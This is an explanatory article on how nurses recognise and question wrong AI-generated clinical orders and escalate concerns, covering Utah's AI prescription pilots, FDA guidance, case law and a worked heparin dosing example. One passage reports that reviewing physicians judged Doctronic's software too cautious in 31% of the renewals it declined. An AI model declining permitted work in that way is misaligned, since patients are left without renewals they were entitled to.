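# How nurses question wrong AI-generated orders and raise concerns within the care team

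## How AI output becomes an order at the bedside

An order is an instruction for a patient's care, such as a drug dose or a blood test, that a nurse or another member of staff carries out. Hospitals keep most of their orders in the electronic health record. For years, its software has also warned of allergies, for example, and offered the standard tests for pneumonia as a checklist. Software that gives clinicians alerts, risk scores or treatment suggestions for a particular patient is usually called clinical decision support. Such software can now supply more of an order than it used to. Statistical models estimate which patients are about to get worse, and language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can turn a conversation in an examination room into a note and draft orders. An AI-generated order is one whose content an AI system triggered, suggested or drafted, regardless of who signed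 it.

Some of these orders are wrong, as some orders always have been, and the nurse who hangs the infusion is often the last person who can stop one. Whether she does depends partly on her training and her standing with colleagues. It also depends on where in the process AI was used, who looked at the order afterward, and how much of this she can see.

### The usual sequence of checks

ABC News (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that state and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed medical professionals. The prescriber is the licensed clinician answerable for an order, usually a physician or nurse practitioner. Registered nurses ordinarily carry out orders rather than prescribe.

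A drug order in a hospital normally passes through three people. The prescriber chooses the treatment, enters it in the record and signs it, usually after the software has checked it against the patient's allergies and other drugs. A pharmacist then reviews it against the patient's weight, kidney function and current medicines before releasing the drug. Finally, the nurse confirms the patient, drug, dose, route and time, commonly by scanning barcodes on the wristband and the package. The nurse also considers whether the order makes sense for the patient and, if it does not, has a professional duty to hold it and ask.

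These checks don't fully back each other up. The prescriber and pharmacist both work largely from the record, so a wrong weight there can get past both of them. The barcode scan confirms that the drug matches the order but doesn't check whether the order is right. Many orders, such as those for blood tests or urinary catheters, never reach a pharmacist, and in an emergency a drug order may not either.

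### An alert that starts a standing protocol

Sepsis, a runaway response to infection that can kill within hours, is the standard example. A model recalculates a risk score as new vital signs and laboratory results arrive, and an alert appears on the nurse's screen or phone when the score crosses a threshold. The hospital may have a standing protocol, a set of pre-approved steps that staff may start without a new individual order when stated conditions are met. Under such a protocol, the nurse confirms the conditions, draws blood cultures, perhaps starts fluids, and tells the physician.

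The physicians and hospital leaders who approved the protocol are responsible for its contents. The prescriber in charge of the patient is responsible for the treatment and usually signs for it afterwards, and the nurse is responsible for her judgement that this patient meets the conditions. If the alert counts as one of those conditions, the nurse, rather than the prescriber, is the first person to consider the order, and the prescriber may hear of it only after she has drawn the blood.

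Alerts for sepsis and deterioration are common in large American hospitals in 2026. A nurse who receives one knows that software raised it and can usually see the score, and some products list the readings that pushed the score up. She mostly cannot see how the model weighs those readings or how often its alerts are false on her kind of unit. Hospitals differ in what they let staff do in response to an alert, and in some it is only a prompt to reassess the patient and call.

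### A suggestion that a prescriber adopts

Here the software suggests an order and a person decides whether to place it. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on which of these tools it regulates, gives examples such as software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, and software that ranks treatments for an irregular heartbeat. The prescriber may accept the suggestion, change it, or decide not to follow it, which is called an override. A prescriber can also ask a chatbot on a phone, which leaves no trace in the record.

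A prescriber who adopts an AI suggestion is as answerable for the order as if the idea had been her own. The order therefore reaches the nurse under the prescriber's name, usually with nothing to show that software proposed the drug or the dose, so the nurse usually can't single out AI-generated orders for extra caution. She can judge the order by its content and, when it looks odd, ask the prescriber where the dose came from.

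This route is the oldest and very probably the most common in its simpler forms, such as interaction warnings and order sets (ready-made groups of orders for a condition). Suggestions that a machine-learning model tailors to one patient are newer, and their share of orders is hard to measure because the order looks the same either way.

### A pended order drafted from the record or a conversation

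A pended order is a complete order in the record that has no effect until a prescriber signs it. Nurses and assistants have long pended orders for physicians to sign. Software can now pend orders too, using the chart or a recording of the visit.

The recording tools, which vendors call ambient scribes, were first built to draft clinical notes from the conversation during a visit. The clinician corrects the draft and files it. *Beyond AI Scribes* (Akula, 2026) reports that by mid-2025 such tools were in 1,744 US hospitals, nearly two-thirds of those that use Epic's health record. Vendors are now building versions that also detect a gap in care during the visit, such as a diabetic patient who takes no statin, and draft an order for the physician to sign. The paper, an opinion piece by a data architect at the health system Midland Health, describes order drafting as the next generation of the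 product, so the hospital count covers only note-taking. Order drafting could spread to those hospitals through a software update, but the count doesn't show how many have switched it on.

Some nurses already encounter AI-generated orders. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute that draws on focus groups, describes a composite nurse who spends part of a night shift checking AI chart summaries and AI-generated orders for errors and suggesting corrections. A composite cannot show how many nurses do this work, but this one illustrates a role that the normal sequence of checks wasn't designed for, in which the nurse proofreads the software's output as well as caring for the patient.

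Formally, the prescriber who signs an order is responsible for it. In practice, Wells and Park write, hospitals often expect nurses to work with untested tools and give them no guidance about who is responsible when a tool makes an error. Before the prescriber signs, the nurse may see the order marked as pended, possibly with its source. Afterwards, it generally looks like any other order, and she is unlikely to have the recording to check it against.

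### Software that renews or issues prescriptions itself

Since January 2026, Utah has let software do part of the prescriber's job. The company Doctronic renews prescriptions by chatbot under the state's regulatory sandbox, a program in which officials set aside particular rules so that a company can test a product. The patient confirms that she lives in Utah, picks a medicine from a list of about 190, answers some questions and pays $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). The software checks a national pharmacy database to confirm that she has a valid prescription. It then either sends the renewal to a local pharmacy or, as ABC News describes, transfers her to a doctor who works for the company. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* excludes new prescriptions, controlled drugs and changes of treatment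 from the pilot.

The pilot is meant to become autonomous, but seven months in, doctors were still reviewing the software's work, according to *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* (Fierce Healthcare). The pilot was then in its first phase, in which company physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before anything goes to a pharmacy. In the second phase, they are to review the next 1,000 afterwards, though Fierce Healthcare describes this phase as a company check of a 10% sample.

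In the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. Agreement rose to 97% when approval by either the first or a second physician counted. Where the software declined to renew, physicians agreed in 69% of cases and thought it too cautious in the rest. Agreement was high, but the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each renewal on the information that the chatbot had gathered. If the chatbot failed to ask about a new symptom, the reviewer had no way to know about it. The volume was also small. Nonalgorithmic reports that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests from January through September. That is about a quarter, so the 72% presumably has a different denominator.

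Other companies have followed, including Legion Health, which is piloting an AI chatbot that renews some psychiatric prescriptions. According to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*, a clinician reviews the first 250 requests before the renewals are issued. The chatbot and clinician must agree on more than 98% of these before the pilot moves on, and then on at least 99% of 1,000 cases that clinicians review afterwards. Pharmacists can escalate a case to someone with more authority or expertise.

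Nolla Health, whose pilot began in September 2026, issues first prescriptions, but only for topical acne treatments. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the pilot's stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the software issues prescriptions alone and a physician reviews them daily. After that, physicians review a weekly sample. The software can choose only among treatment pathways that people have already approved. A third refill service, August AI, had permission but had not begun by early October.

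It is unsettled who is responsible for a wrong prescription issued by this route. While a physician approves each request, that physician is the prescriber. Once that approval is no longer required, there is only a company, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy states that a company in the sandbox must still meet every legal requirement its agreement does not adjust. Doctronic says it carries malpractice insurance for its AI. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, the legal scholar Michelle Mello observes that the courts have not worked out liability, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet." Federal law complicates the matter further because a state can waive only its own rules. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the FDA has signaled it does not plan to intervene. Utah's Medical Licensing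 Board learned of the Doctronic pilot after it launched and called for its immediate suspension, STAT News (2026) reported.

All of this happens outside hospitals and, in 2026, on a very small scale. A hospital nurse sees such a prescription when she records what a newly arrived patient takes at home. She may not be able to tell from the bottle that no one has examined him for that drug in a year.

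### What a signature shows

When a prescriber adopts a suggestion or approves a pended order, her signature is the step between the software and the patient. It shows that someone with the right login approved the order, but it does not prove that anyone checked it. The record may include the time of the click, but not whether the prescriber read the order first or compared it with anything. If a physician signs twelve pended orders at the end of a clinic, the signatures look the same whether she spent a second or a minute on each.

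A draft also means the prescriber no longer has to think of the drug and dose herself. She can sign it if she sees nothing wrong, but some faults are hard to see in a draft. *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro et al., 2025) points out that a clinician can recognise a false statement on the page but will notice an omission only if she remembers what the patient said. That is harder when she reviews her notes after seeing several more patients.

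El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) extend the point to nurses in *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, arguing that having a professional at the end of a workflow does not show that the review was informed, timely or independent. Their review covered 28 reports. Thirteen described systems that met the full definition of an agent, roughly software that takes several steps and changes course according to what it finds. Only two of these evaluated live work between nurses and AI, and none of the 28 tested what happens to accountability after an AI error. The case against trusting the signature therefore rests on how the work is arranged, and there is little direct measurement in nursing to support it.

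### How these orders go wrong

The most common fault is missing or old data. A dose that was right for yesterday's kidney function may be dangerous for a patient who has since stopped passing urine, and the software uses yesterday's result until someone enters a new one. Software outside the hospital may have no patient record at all. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) discusses whether Doctronic should need access to a patient's existing health record before renewing a drug, and weighs the benefits against how little information prescribers often have when they renew.

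A wrong weight or unit can produce a wrong dose even when the software calculates correctly. For example, a child who weighs 44 pounds (20 kilograms) should get 300 milligrams of a drug dosed at 15 milligrams per kilogram. If someone has typed 44 into a field that expects kilograms, the software will propose 660 milligrams, and neither the formula nor the drug will look wrong to anyone reading the order. A nurse who has just lifted the child onto the bed is better placed than the pharmacist to notice the error.

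A model may also be used on a patient unlike those in its training data. One trained on records from general adult wards may give a misleading score for a pregnant woman, whose resting heart rate is normally higher, or a man on dialysis, whose blood tests are always abnormal. The output may show no sign of the error, since the score is reported to the same number of digits as any other.

Inventing content is a fault specific to software that writes, but in a study by Biro and colleagues, AI scribes left things out far more often. Medical residents and researchers read 11 scripts, based on real outpatient visits, aloud to two commercial scribes. The residents then checked the 44 draft notes and found 127 errors in 31 of them. Omissions made up 88 of the errors, including an ear examination that did not record which ear. Only 10 were additions, such as a note that had the patient taking a medicine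 for flare-ups when she had not mentioned any for some time. A statement like that could lead software to draft a refill. The team tested few cases, in 2024 and outside a real clinic, so the rates are a poor guide to current products. The imbalance between omissions and additions is the more useful finding, because readers tend to look for additions and miss omissions.

### Automation bias and its two errors

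Automation bias is the tendency to give automated advice more weight than the other evidence warrants. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024), a study of hiring software, quotes an older definition by Mosier and colleagues that describes automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing." The bias leads to two kinds of mistake.

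- A commission error is doing something wrong because the system advised it. A nurse gives the insulin dose on the screen although the meter in her hand shows that the patient's sugar is already low.
- An omission error is failing to act because the system gave no warning. A patient is clammy and newly confused, and the nurse does not call anyone because the sepsis score has stayed low.

Because that definition specifies "other available evidence", a nurse who carries out an order whose flaw she had no means of seeing has not shown automation bias. Strictly, a nurse who gives a wrong dose because a physician signed for it, without knowing that software proposed it, has not shown it either, since she was deferring to a colleague. The physician may have trusted the software too much, and the nurse then follows the order on the physician's authority. People can also make the opposite mistake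 of rejecting automated advice that would have improved their decisions, which Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach call disuse.

### What the FDA expects a clinician to be able to review

The FDA takes automation bias into account in its guidance on decision support software, which it issued on January 6, 2026 and reissued with a minor correction on January 29. The guidance addresses only which of this software counts as a medical device and so falls under the agency's oversight. Software for health care professionals does not count as a device if it meets four criteria. It must not analyze medical images or signals such as a heart tracing, it must work from ordinary medical information, and it must support a professional's judgement without directing it. The professional must also be able to "independently review the basis" of a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

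To meet that last criterion, the FDA recommends that developers provide:

1. the purpose of the software, its intended user and the patients it is for;
2. the information it needs as input, with the quality that information must have;
3. a plain-language account of how the developers built and tested the algorithm, including whether they used AI, what data they relied on and how it performed in clinical studies;
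4. the facts about this particular patient that bear on the recommendation, with a note of anything missing, corrupted or unexpected.

In one of the agency's examples, a program reads a patient's record after a mammogram and lists options for follow-up. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, and the doctor has plenty of time to think. The program still fails the agency's test because the doctor cannot tell which facts from the record it used, how the training cases compare with her own patients, or which variables drove the result.

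Software for urgent decisions fails the criterion. The FDA reasons that automation bias grows when there is no time to consider other information, so it treats software that raises an alarm when it detects sepsis as a device. Order sets for a clinician to choose from can stay outside its oversight. The law firm Covington (2026), in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, notes that the agency has kept its overall approach to time-critical software since 2022 and still has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

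The FDA guidance is not binding, and it gives nobody at the bedside a right to an explanation. Classifying a sepsis alert as a device puts it under FDA oversight, but doesn't give the nurse more time or show her the model's reasoning. Much of the recommended information may also appear in the product's labeling, which need not be on the screen where she reads the order. The FDA counts registered nurses as health care professionals, so software for nurses faces the same test as software for physicians. But the recommended explanation is for the software's intended user. When that user is the physician, developers can follow every FDA recommendation and the nurse will still receive only the order.

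## Professional rules for questioning an order

A nurse who receives only the order still has to decide whether to carry it out, under rules that predate the software. In the United States, state nursing boards license nurses and can discipline them, and civil courts decide whether a nurse who followed a bad order, or the nurse's hospital, must pay for the harm. Professional associations publish ethical guidance, which isn't law, though courts often admit it as evidence of what a careful nurse would do. Boards and associations have also begun to publish statements on AI, which keep the nurse's existing duty to decide whether to carry out an order.

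### A nursing board's rule

In Texas, a nurse's duty to her patient supersedes any facility policy or physician's order, according to the summary of the Texas Board of Nursing's *Position Statements*, which the board last reviewed in January 2026. The statements do not have the force of law, but they interpret rules that do. Under one of these, rule 217.11, a nurse must consult the appropriate licensed practitioner to clarify any order she "has reason to believe is inaccurate, non-efficacious or contraindicated." If she then decides not to give the treatment, she must notify whoever ordered it. A breach can lead to action against her license even if no patient was harmed.

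The rule applies regardless of where an order came from, including a dose that software drafted and a physician signed. "Reason to believe" is a low standard. The nurse doesn't need proof that an order is wrong before she asks about it; a dose that looks odd for her patient is enough. She must consult a licensed practitioner, and querying the software again doesn't meet that requirement. The rule also requires her to know why she is giving a drug and what it does, to make a reasonable effort to get training on unfamiliar technology, and to chart her contacts with colleagues about significant events.

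It is harder to apply these rules to standing protocols because no prescriber has written an order for the specific patient. The Texas Board of Nursing notes that only a physician can issue standing orders of this kind. The orders should state the conditions for starting them and any circumstances that require the nurse to contact the physician at once. A sepsis alert therefore can't authorise anything by itself. If the nurse's examination suggests something other than sepsis, she has reason to doubt that the patient meets the protocol's conditions, and the person to ask is the physician in charge.

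The board's view that the duty outranks an order comes from *Lunsford v. Board of Nurse Examiners*, a 1983 Texas appeal. A man with severe chest pain arrived at a small rural hospital, and Nurse Lunsford told his friend to drive him to a larger one 24 miles away. The man died five miles into the journey. Lunsford argued that the physician, who never saw the man, had told her he needed to go there, and that hospital policy was to transfer heart attack patients. The court upheld the board's discipline because she knew enough to recognise the emergency and so had a duty to assess the man, try to stabilise him and tell the physician how ill he was. The ruling makes it hard for Texas nurses to argue that they only did as the doctor said, although the case did not involve a wrong dose.

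### What courts have expected of nurses

The Louisiana Court of Appeal's *Norton v. Argonaut Insurance Company* (1962) concerns a nurse who doubted an order and asked about it, but whose patient still died. In January 1960, a cardiologist in Baton Rouge ordered 3 cc of Lanoxin, a heart drug, for a three-month-old girl, to be given once that day. He meant the oral liquid, which her mother was already giving her, but he didn't specify the form or the route. Florence Evans, the senior nurse on duty, had done mostly administrative work for some years and knew the drug only as an injection. In that form, 3 cc contained 0.75 milligrams, five times as much as the same volume of the oral liquid.

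The dose looked large to her. She asked a consulting heart surgeon, who replied that if the cardiologist had written 3 cc, he meant 3 cc. She asked another physician, who agreed that the dose was large. He later testified that he had thought she meant 1 cc and had told her to call the prescriber, but she remembered him saying that he supposed he would give it. She gave the injection, and the baby died about an hour and a quarter later.

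The court found Evans negligent for giving a drug she didn't know and for departing from the usual practice of calling the prescriber. It held that a nurse in doubt must make "absolutely certain what the doctor intended both as to dosage and route." If she asks somebody else, she must make herself understood beyond the possibility of error. The court also found the cardiologist negligent and rejected his insurer's argument that the nurse's mistake was so gross that it excused his.

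Both physicians had addressed whether the cardiologist meant what he wrote, but in the court's view neither learned what Evans was about to inject. An AI-generated order can lead to the same misunderstanding. If a nurse asks only whether the physician signed for a dose, the answer will be yes, and she still won't know whether the order is right. She needs to state the drug, dose and route she is about to give, and say what looks wrong.

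Sometimes the prescriber does not act on a nurse's concern. For this situation, lawyers usually cite *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), decided by the Supreme Court of Illinois. An 18-year-old broke his leg playing college football, and a physician put it in a cast. His toes swelled and darkened, then went cold, and he eventually lost the leg below the knee. The court held that the jury could reasonably find that skilled nurses would have recognised the failing circulation. Their duty was then to tell the attending physician and, if he failed to act, to tell the hospital authorities. This duty is the legal origin of the hospital chain of command, a fixed sequence of people to whom staff take an unresolved concern. However, the nurses in *Darling* had failed to watch and report, rather than carried out a wrong order, and the verdict could also stand on the hospital's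 failure to require a consultation.

Courts have not always required so much of nurses. *The Law of Nursing Malpractice* describes *Carrigan v. Sacred Heart Hospital*, decided in 1962, the same year as *Norton*, in which New Hampshire's highest court held that the nurses did not have to disregard a physician's orders or try to have them changed. In 1968 New York's highest court called following orders the nursing staff's primary duty, with an exception for orders that the staff know to be clearly contraindicated. Later decisions extended the exception to orders that the staff should have known were clearly contraindicated.

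*The Scope of a Nurse's Duty of Care in Utah*, by Worel, Wirtes and Young, traces this line of cases and adds others that are tougher on hospitals. In 1977, for example, West Virginia's supreme court reinstated a verdict against a hospital, relying largely on the hospital's own nursing manual. The manual required the nurse to call the department chairman or another doctor if the first doctor did nothing further, and she had not done so. The article dates from 2010 and advises lawyers who sue hospitals, so it favors cases they can use. It advises them to request the hospital's chain-of-command policy early in a lawsuit, which shows that a nurse who ignores the policy can give the plaintiff evidence.

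The New York test and the Texas rule can give different answers about the same order. A nurse who suspects that a dose is based on an old kidney result has reason to believe it is inaccurate, so in Texas she must ask about it. But the order may not be "clearly contraindicated", so a court applying the New York test might not hold her liable for following it. Many faults in AI-generated orders similarly give a nurse reason for doubt without being obvious. None of these cases involved software that proposed an order, and they don't settle how a court would divide the blame among a vendor whose product contributed to the error, the physician who signed the order and a nurse who didn't question it.

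### What the guidance on AI adds

In *The Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice*, Stokes (2022) states the American Nurses Association's position that AI assists a nurse's judgement and does not replace it. Stokes quotes the association's code of ethics, under which nurses remain accountable "even in instances of system or technology failure." Nurses who bring AI into their practice are also responsible for ensuring that it is valid. Yet Stokes acknowledges that expecting transparency is unrealistic because the algorithms in many health record systems are trade secrets. Since nurses cannot validate a model they aren't allowed to inspect, it would be fairer to hold them responsible for comparing its output with the patient's condition.

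The College of Registered Nurses of Alberta, which regulates registered nurses in the Canadian province, gives more practical advice in *Artificial Intelligence*. It says nurses should check recommendations from decision support software for accuracy, bias and whether they apply to the patient. They should also keep up skills such as dosage calculation so that they can check the software's output. The advice includes a sample chart entry for a suspected urinary infection, which records what the AI suggested, what the nurse checked it against and what she decided. This assumes the nurse knows AI is involved, and the college acknowledges that people sometimes use AI without realising it. When a nurse can't verify an output herself, the college recommends seeking guarantees from the employer or vendor. That is reasonable when a hospital is introducing a tool, but it doesn't help a nurse who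 has a dose due at two in the morning.

In the United States, the American Academy of Nursing's February 2026 position statement, *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, comes closest to addressing the problem. It warns that nurses may suffer moral distress when an AI recommendation conflicts with their judgement, and calls for "transparent escalation pathways" in response. But it doesn't describe such a pathway, and none of its 13 policy recommendations mentions one. The recommendations do include plain-language disclosure whenever AI is used in treatment planning or decision support, which would make it easier for nurses to tell when AI was involved. The Texas board has also added a statement on AI that ties its advice to the existing rules.

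These documents add two tasks to a nurse's older duty to question orders: noticing that AI contributed to an order, and telling someone who can get the tool fixed. They don't change whom a nurse must ask or when a nurse may refuse.

In *NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework*, Alqaisi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) tried to make advice like this easy for nurses to remember at the bedside. From a review of 14 publications, they derived seven reminders: navigate AI outputs critically, understand their limits, recognise your accountability, safeguard the patient, evaluate the evidence, apply clinical judgement, and integrate AI literacy into practice. The framework was first called NURSE-AI, after the initials of these reminders. The team renamed it because another publication had already used that name, but kept the same seven items, so the new name does not work as a mnemonic for them.

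Thirty-one nurses and other health professionals, most of them in Jordan, rated how relevant each item on the list was. On average, 78% judged an item relevant, below the team's 90% benchmark. The item on human oversight scored highest, with 29 of the 31 judging it relevant. Among the 18 raters with expertise in AI or nursing informatics, the average was slightly lower, at about 74%. The team has not tested the list at the bedside. The list includes a sound rule that nurses should override AI when the clinical signs contradict it, but it doesn't specify whom they should call next.

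### From first doubt to a corrected order

A fuller procedure has to draw on the rules, the court cases and ordinary hospital practice. At least one rule or court decision supports each of the following: asking the prescriber, going up the chain of command if the prescriber doesn't act, and charting the exchange. The remaining steps rest on custom and expert opinion. None of the eight steps comes from a trial with AI-generated orders.

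1. Hold the doubtful part. The nurse stops the drug, dose or test that worries her and carries on with the rest of the patient's care. If a pump is already running, she may need to pause it and call for help immediately.
2. Examine the patient and check the source data. She looks for whatever the order took for granted, such as the weight, the allergies, the latest kidney result and the doses already given. She then works out the dose herself, on paper or a calculator, from a value that she has measured or confirmed.
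3. Find out whether AI shaped the order, and who signed it. Some records label a drafted order, and in others she has to ask. This should take seconds, because a wrong dose is wrong whoever thought of it. The answer matters mainly for the next conversation, in which the prescriber may be working out the dose for the first time.
4. Ask the prescriber to confirm or change the order. She tells him exactly what she would be giving and what doesn't fit, and asks him to look at the underlying data. "That's what the system recommended" is not a confirmation. She needs the prescriber's own reason.
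5. Restate the concern if he brushes it aside. He may have been half listening, or have taken the call for a routine query.
6. Go up the chain of command. She usually starts with the charge nurse, who runs the unit during the shift, and then the nursing supervisor. On the medical side the order is commonly the attending physician, if a trainee wrote the order, and then the head of the department. A pharmacist can give a second opinion on a drug at any point. Hospitals set their own sequences, so she should know hers before she needs it.
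7. Document what happened. The chart should show what she observed, whom she told and when, what they replied, and what she gave or withheld.
8. Report the event. The chart serves this patient, and an incident report serves the next one. It should name the tool and describe the input, the output and the correction, so that the people who maintain the software can reproduce the fault. If the software is a medical device, the nurse can also report it to the FDA through its MedWatch program.

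Withholding a drug without telling anyone is itself a failure. *Feds slap Houston Methodist Willowbrook Hospital with citation*, a post on Painter Law Firm's blog, describes a nurse who did not give a patient's clonidine, a blood pressure drug. She neither told the physician nor charted a reason, and federal authorities cited the hospital. She may have been right to withhold the drug, but the physician had no chance to agree or to order something else.

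A nurse risks the most at the sixth step, and her legal protection from retaliation depends on the state. A good policy makes the step less personal. If it requires nurses to report two unanswered concerns to the charge nurse, a nurse who does so is following procedure, and the prescriber has less reason to take it as an attack.

### SBAR, CUS and the two-challenge rule

Hospitals teach several set forms of words for these conversations. SBAR stands for situation, background, assessment and recommendation. It came from the US Navy's submarine service, and the health system Kaiser Permanente adapted it for hospitals. The form puts the reason for the call first and ends with a request, so the listener doesn't have to guess what the nurse wants. Suppose that an AI tool has drafted a dose of gentamicin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys, from yesterday's blood test. The nurse might say:

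- Situation: "I'm calling about Mr. Lee in bed 12. He has 400 milligrams of gentamicin due now, and I'm holding it."
- Background: "The record shows that the AI tool drafted the order and you signed it at seven. It used yesterday's creatinine, which was 1.0. Today's is 2.6, and he has hardly passed any urine since midnight."
- Assessment: "I think his kidneys are failing and the dose is too high."
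- Recommendation: "Please look at today's result while I'm on the line, and change the order or tell me why you want this dose."

The nurse mentions the tool in the background line but doesn't make it the complaint, because a prescriber who hears "the AI got it wrong" may start defending the software or apologising for it instead of addressing the creatinine. In the last line, the nurse asks him to open the result because the draft looks just as plausible when he rereads it.

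Nurses use CUS when a colleague hasn't taken in their concern. The letters stand for concerned, uncomfortable and safety, and each phrase is firmer than the one before: "I'm concerned that this dose is based on an old result. I'm uncomfortable giving it. This is a safety issue." CUS works only if the staff have had the same training and know that "safety" means stop and look. To anyone else, the word may sound like ordinary worry.

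Under the two-challenge rule, a person who gets no adequate response states the concern a second time. If that fails too, they take stronger action or go up the chain of command. The rule comes from aviation, where crews had to learn to challenge a captain. It limits how long a nurse tries to persuade one person, and it makes clear to that person that the first "it's fine" will not end the matter. A second challenge is better if it includes a new fact, such as a repeat measurement. CUS and the two-challenge rule are both part of TeamSTEPPS, a teamwork course that the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality developed with the Department of Defense. Researchers have tested speaking-up training mostly in simulations, with mixed results.

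### When waiting is also dangerous

Holding an order is often not the safe choice, and the procedure so far does not account for this. The Texas rule that requires nurses to clarify a doubtful order also requires them to take the nursing measures needed to stabilise the patient. In an emergency, both duties apply at the same time.

Most urgent orders come in bundles, and a nurse can question one part while carrying out the others. A typical sepsis protocol calls for blood cultures, a lactate test, antibiotics and, for a patient with low blood pressure, a large volume of fluid, often 30 milliliters per kilogram, or 2.1 liters for someone who weighs 70 kilograms. If the patient has kidney failure and makes no urine, the fluid may end up in the lungs. An emergency nurse in Nevada faced this conflict with a dialysis patient. In such a case, a nurse can draw the blood at once and start the antibiotics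 after checking the allergies and the dose. She disputes only the fluid, and asks a physician to come to the bedside while the rest goes ahead.

The safe part of an order depends on what the nurse can undo. Staff can add fluid ten minutes later, but they can't easily remove it from a patient without working kidneys. But a slightly high first dose of an antibiotic will usually do less harm than an hour without one, so a small doubt about the dose is a reason to phone while preparing it rather than withhold it.

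She should not quietly give half the dose, because a smaller dose is a new order and needs a prescriber. She can ask the prescriber, "Can I give 250 milliliters now, and will you come and reassess him before we give more?" If the prescriber agrees, treatment can begin while they discuss the rest.

Some orders have no part that is safe to carry out. When the disputed treatment is the one the patient needs immediately, phoning up the chain of command is too slow. Many hospitals have a rapid response team, a small group with intensive care skills that any member of staff can call to a patient who is getting worse. The team brings someone who can see the patient and has the authority to decide. This advice is also based on custom, and trials of AI-generated orders haven't measured how long a nurse can safely spend arguing.

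### A worked example: heparin and the wrong unit

This case is invented. A 58-year-old woman comes to an emergency department short of breath, and a scan shows a clot in her lung. She tells the clerk she weighs 150 pounds, and the clerk types 150 into a field meant for kilograms. An AI tool in the record reads the scan report and drafts an order for heparin, which stops clots from growing. A resident, a physician in training, signs it. A pharmacist sees the same weight and approves the dose.

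Treatment for such a clot usually starts with a bolus (a single rapid dose) of 80 units per kilogram, followed by an infusion of 18 units per kilogram per hour. The American College of Chest Physicians suggested these figures in its 2012 guideline, and many hospital protocols use them. Patients with some heart conditions get less, so the nurse has to check the dose against the right protocol as well as the right weight.

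| | Draft, at 150 kg | Correct, at 68 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Bolus (80 units/kg) | 12,000 units | 5,440 units |
| Infusion (18 units/kg/hour) | 2,700 units/hour | 1,224 units/hour |

The draft's arithmetic is right, but both doses are 2.2 times too high. The American product label offers a check that doesn't depend on the record. For a 68-kilogram adult, it gives a first injection (bolus) of 5,000 units, then 20,000 to 40,000 units over 24 hours. The correct infusion is about 29,400 units a day, and the draft's is 64,800. Many hospitals also cap the bolus, often at 10,000 units. A cap at that level would have stopped this order, but the hospital in the example has none.

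At 7:40 p.m. the nurse, Dana, sees that the order lists the patient's weight as 150 kg (330 pounds). The patient plainly weighs less than that, so Dana leaves the heparin in its packaging. She keeps the oxygen and heart monitor going and sends the blood tests the team needs before heparin starts. Then she weighs the patient on the bed scale, gets 68 kg, and calculates a bolus of 5,440 units (80 units/kg × 68 kg). She confirms that nobody has given any heparin yet. The order details show that the AI tool drafted the order and the resident signed it at 7:31.

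The nurse phones the resident. "I have a heparin bolus of 12,000 units for Ms. Alvarez, and I'm holding it. The order uses a weight of 150 kilograms, but I just weighed her and she's 68. I calculate a bolus of 5,440 units. Can you check her weight in the chart and correct the order?" The resident, who is with another patient, says the tool calculates the dose from the chart and pharmacy has already approved it.

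Both statements are true, but neither addresses her concern. Dana tries again. "I'm concerned that the chart has her weight in pounds. I'm uncomfortable giving more than twice the dose. This is a safety issue, and she needs the right dose now." This time he opens the record, sees the number and cancels the order. If he had refused, she would have gone to the charge nurse and the attending physician, and asked the pharmacist to recalculate the dose in the meantime. She would not have given 5,440 units on her own authority, even if she was sure of her calculation.

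They correct the weight before anyone writes a new order, because otherwise the tool would draft the same dose again. The resident enters a bolus of 5,440 units and an infusion of 1,224 units an hour, and the pharmacist checks both against the new weight. A second nurse works out the dose independently and checks the pump. The bolus goes in at 7:56, sixteen minutes after Dana first read the order. Delaying treatment for a clot in the lung is risky, so she weighed the patient and phoned straight away, and left finding out how the error arose until later.

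Her chart entry reads: "Heparin 12,000 units held at 7:40. Order based on 150 kg; measured weight 68 kg. Dr. Shah informed at 7:46, order changed to 5,440 units. Given at 7:56. No bleeding." In the incident report, she adds details that don't belong in the chart: the weight field accepted 150 without requiring a unit, the tool drafted an order for a high-risk drug from a weight nobody had measured, and the physician and the pharmacist both approved the order. The software team can add a prompt for the unit, require a measured weight before the tool drafts heparin orders, and search for other patients whose weight appears to have more than doubled since their last visit.

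## Incidents in which nurses met a wrong computer recommendation

The nurse in the heparin example could prove that a number was wrong, and the prescriber listened the second time she asked. Most nurses who have described real cases publicly had weaker evidence. In Nevada, an emergency nurse refused to follow a protocol triggered by a sepsis alert. In California, a cancer nurse followed one that she believed was wrong for her patient. In San Francisco in 2013, a nurse gave a teenager 38½ antibiotic tablets when he should have had one. The San Francisco order came from software that did not use AI, but the case is the best documented of the three, and an AI-generated drug order may pass through the same checks today.

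### A sepsis flag for a dialysis patient in Nevada

Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, was helping in the emergency department when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. While he listened to the ambulance report, the hospital's electronic system flagged her for sepsis. The fullest account is Hilke Schellmann's February 2026 Scientific American article, *AI enters the exam room*, which places the incident "a few years ago."

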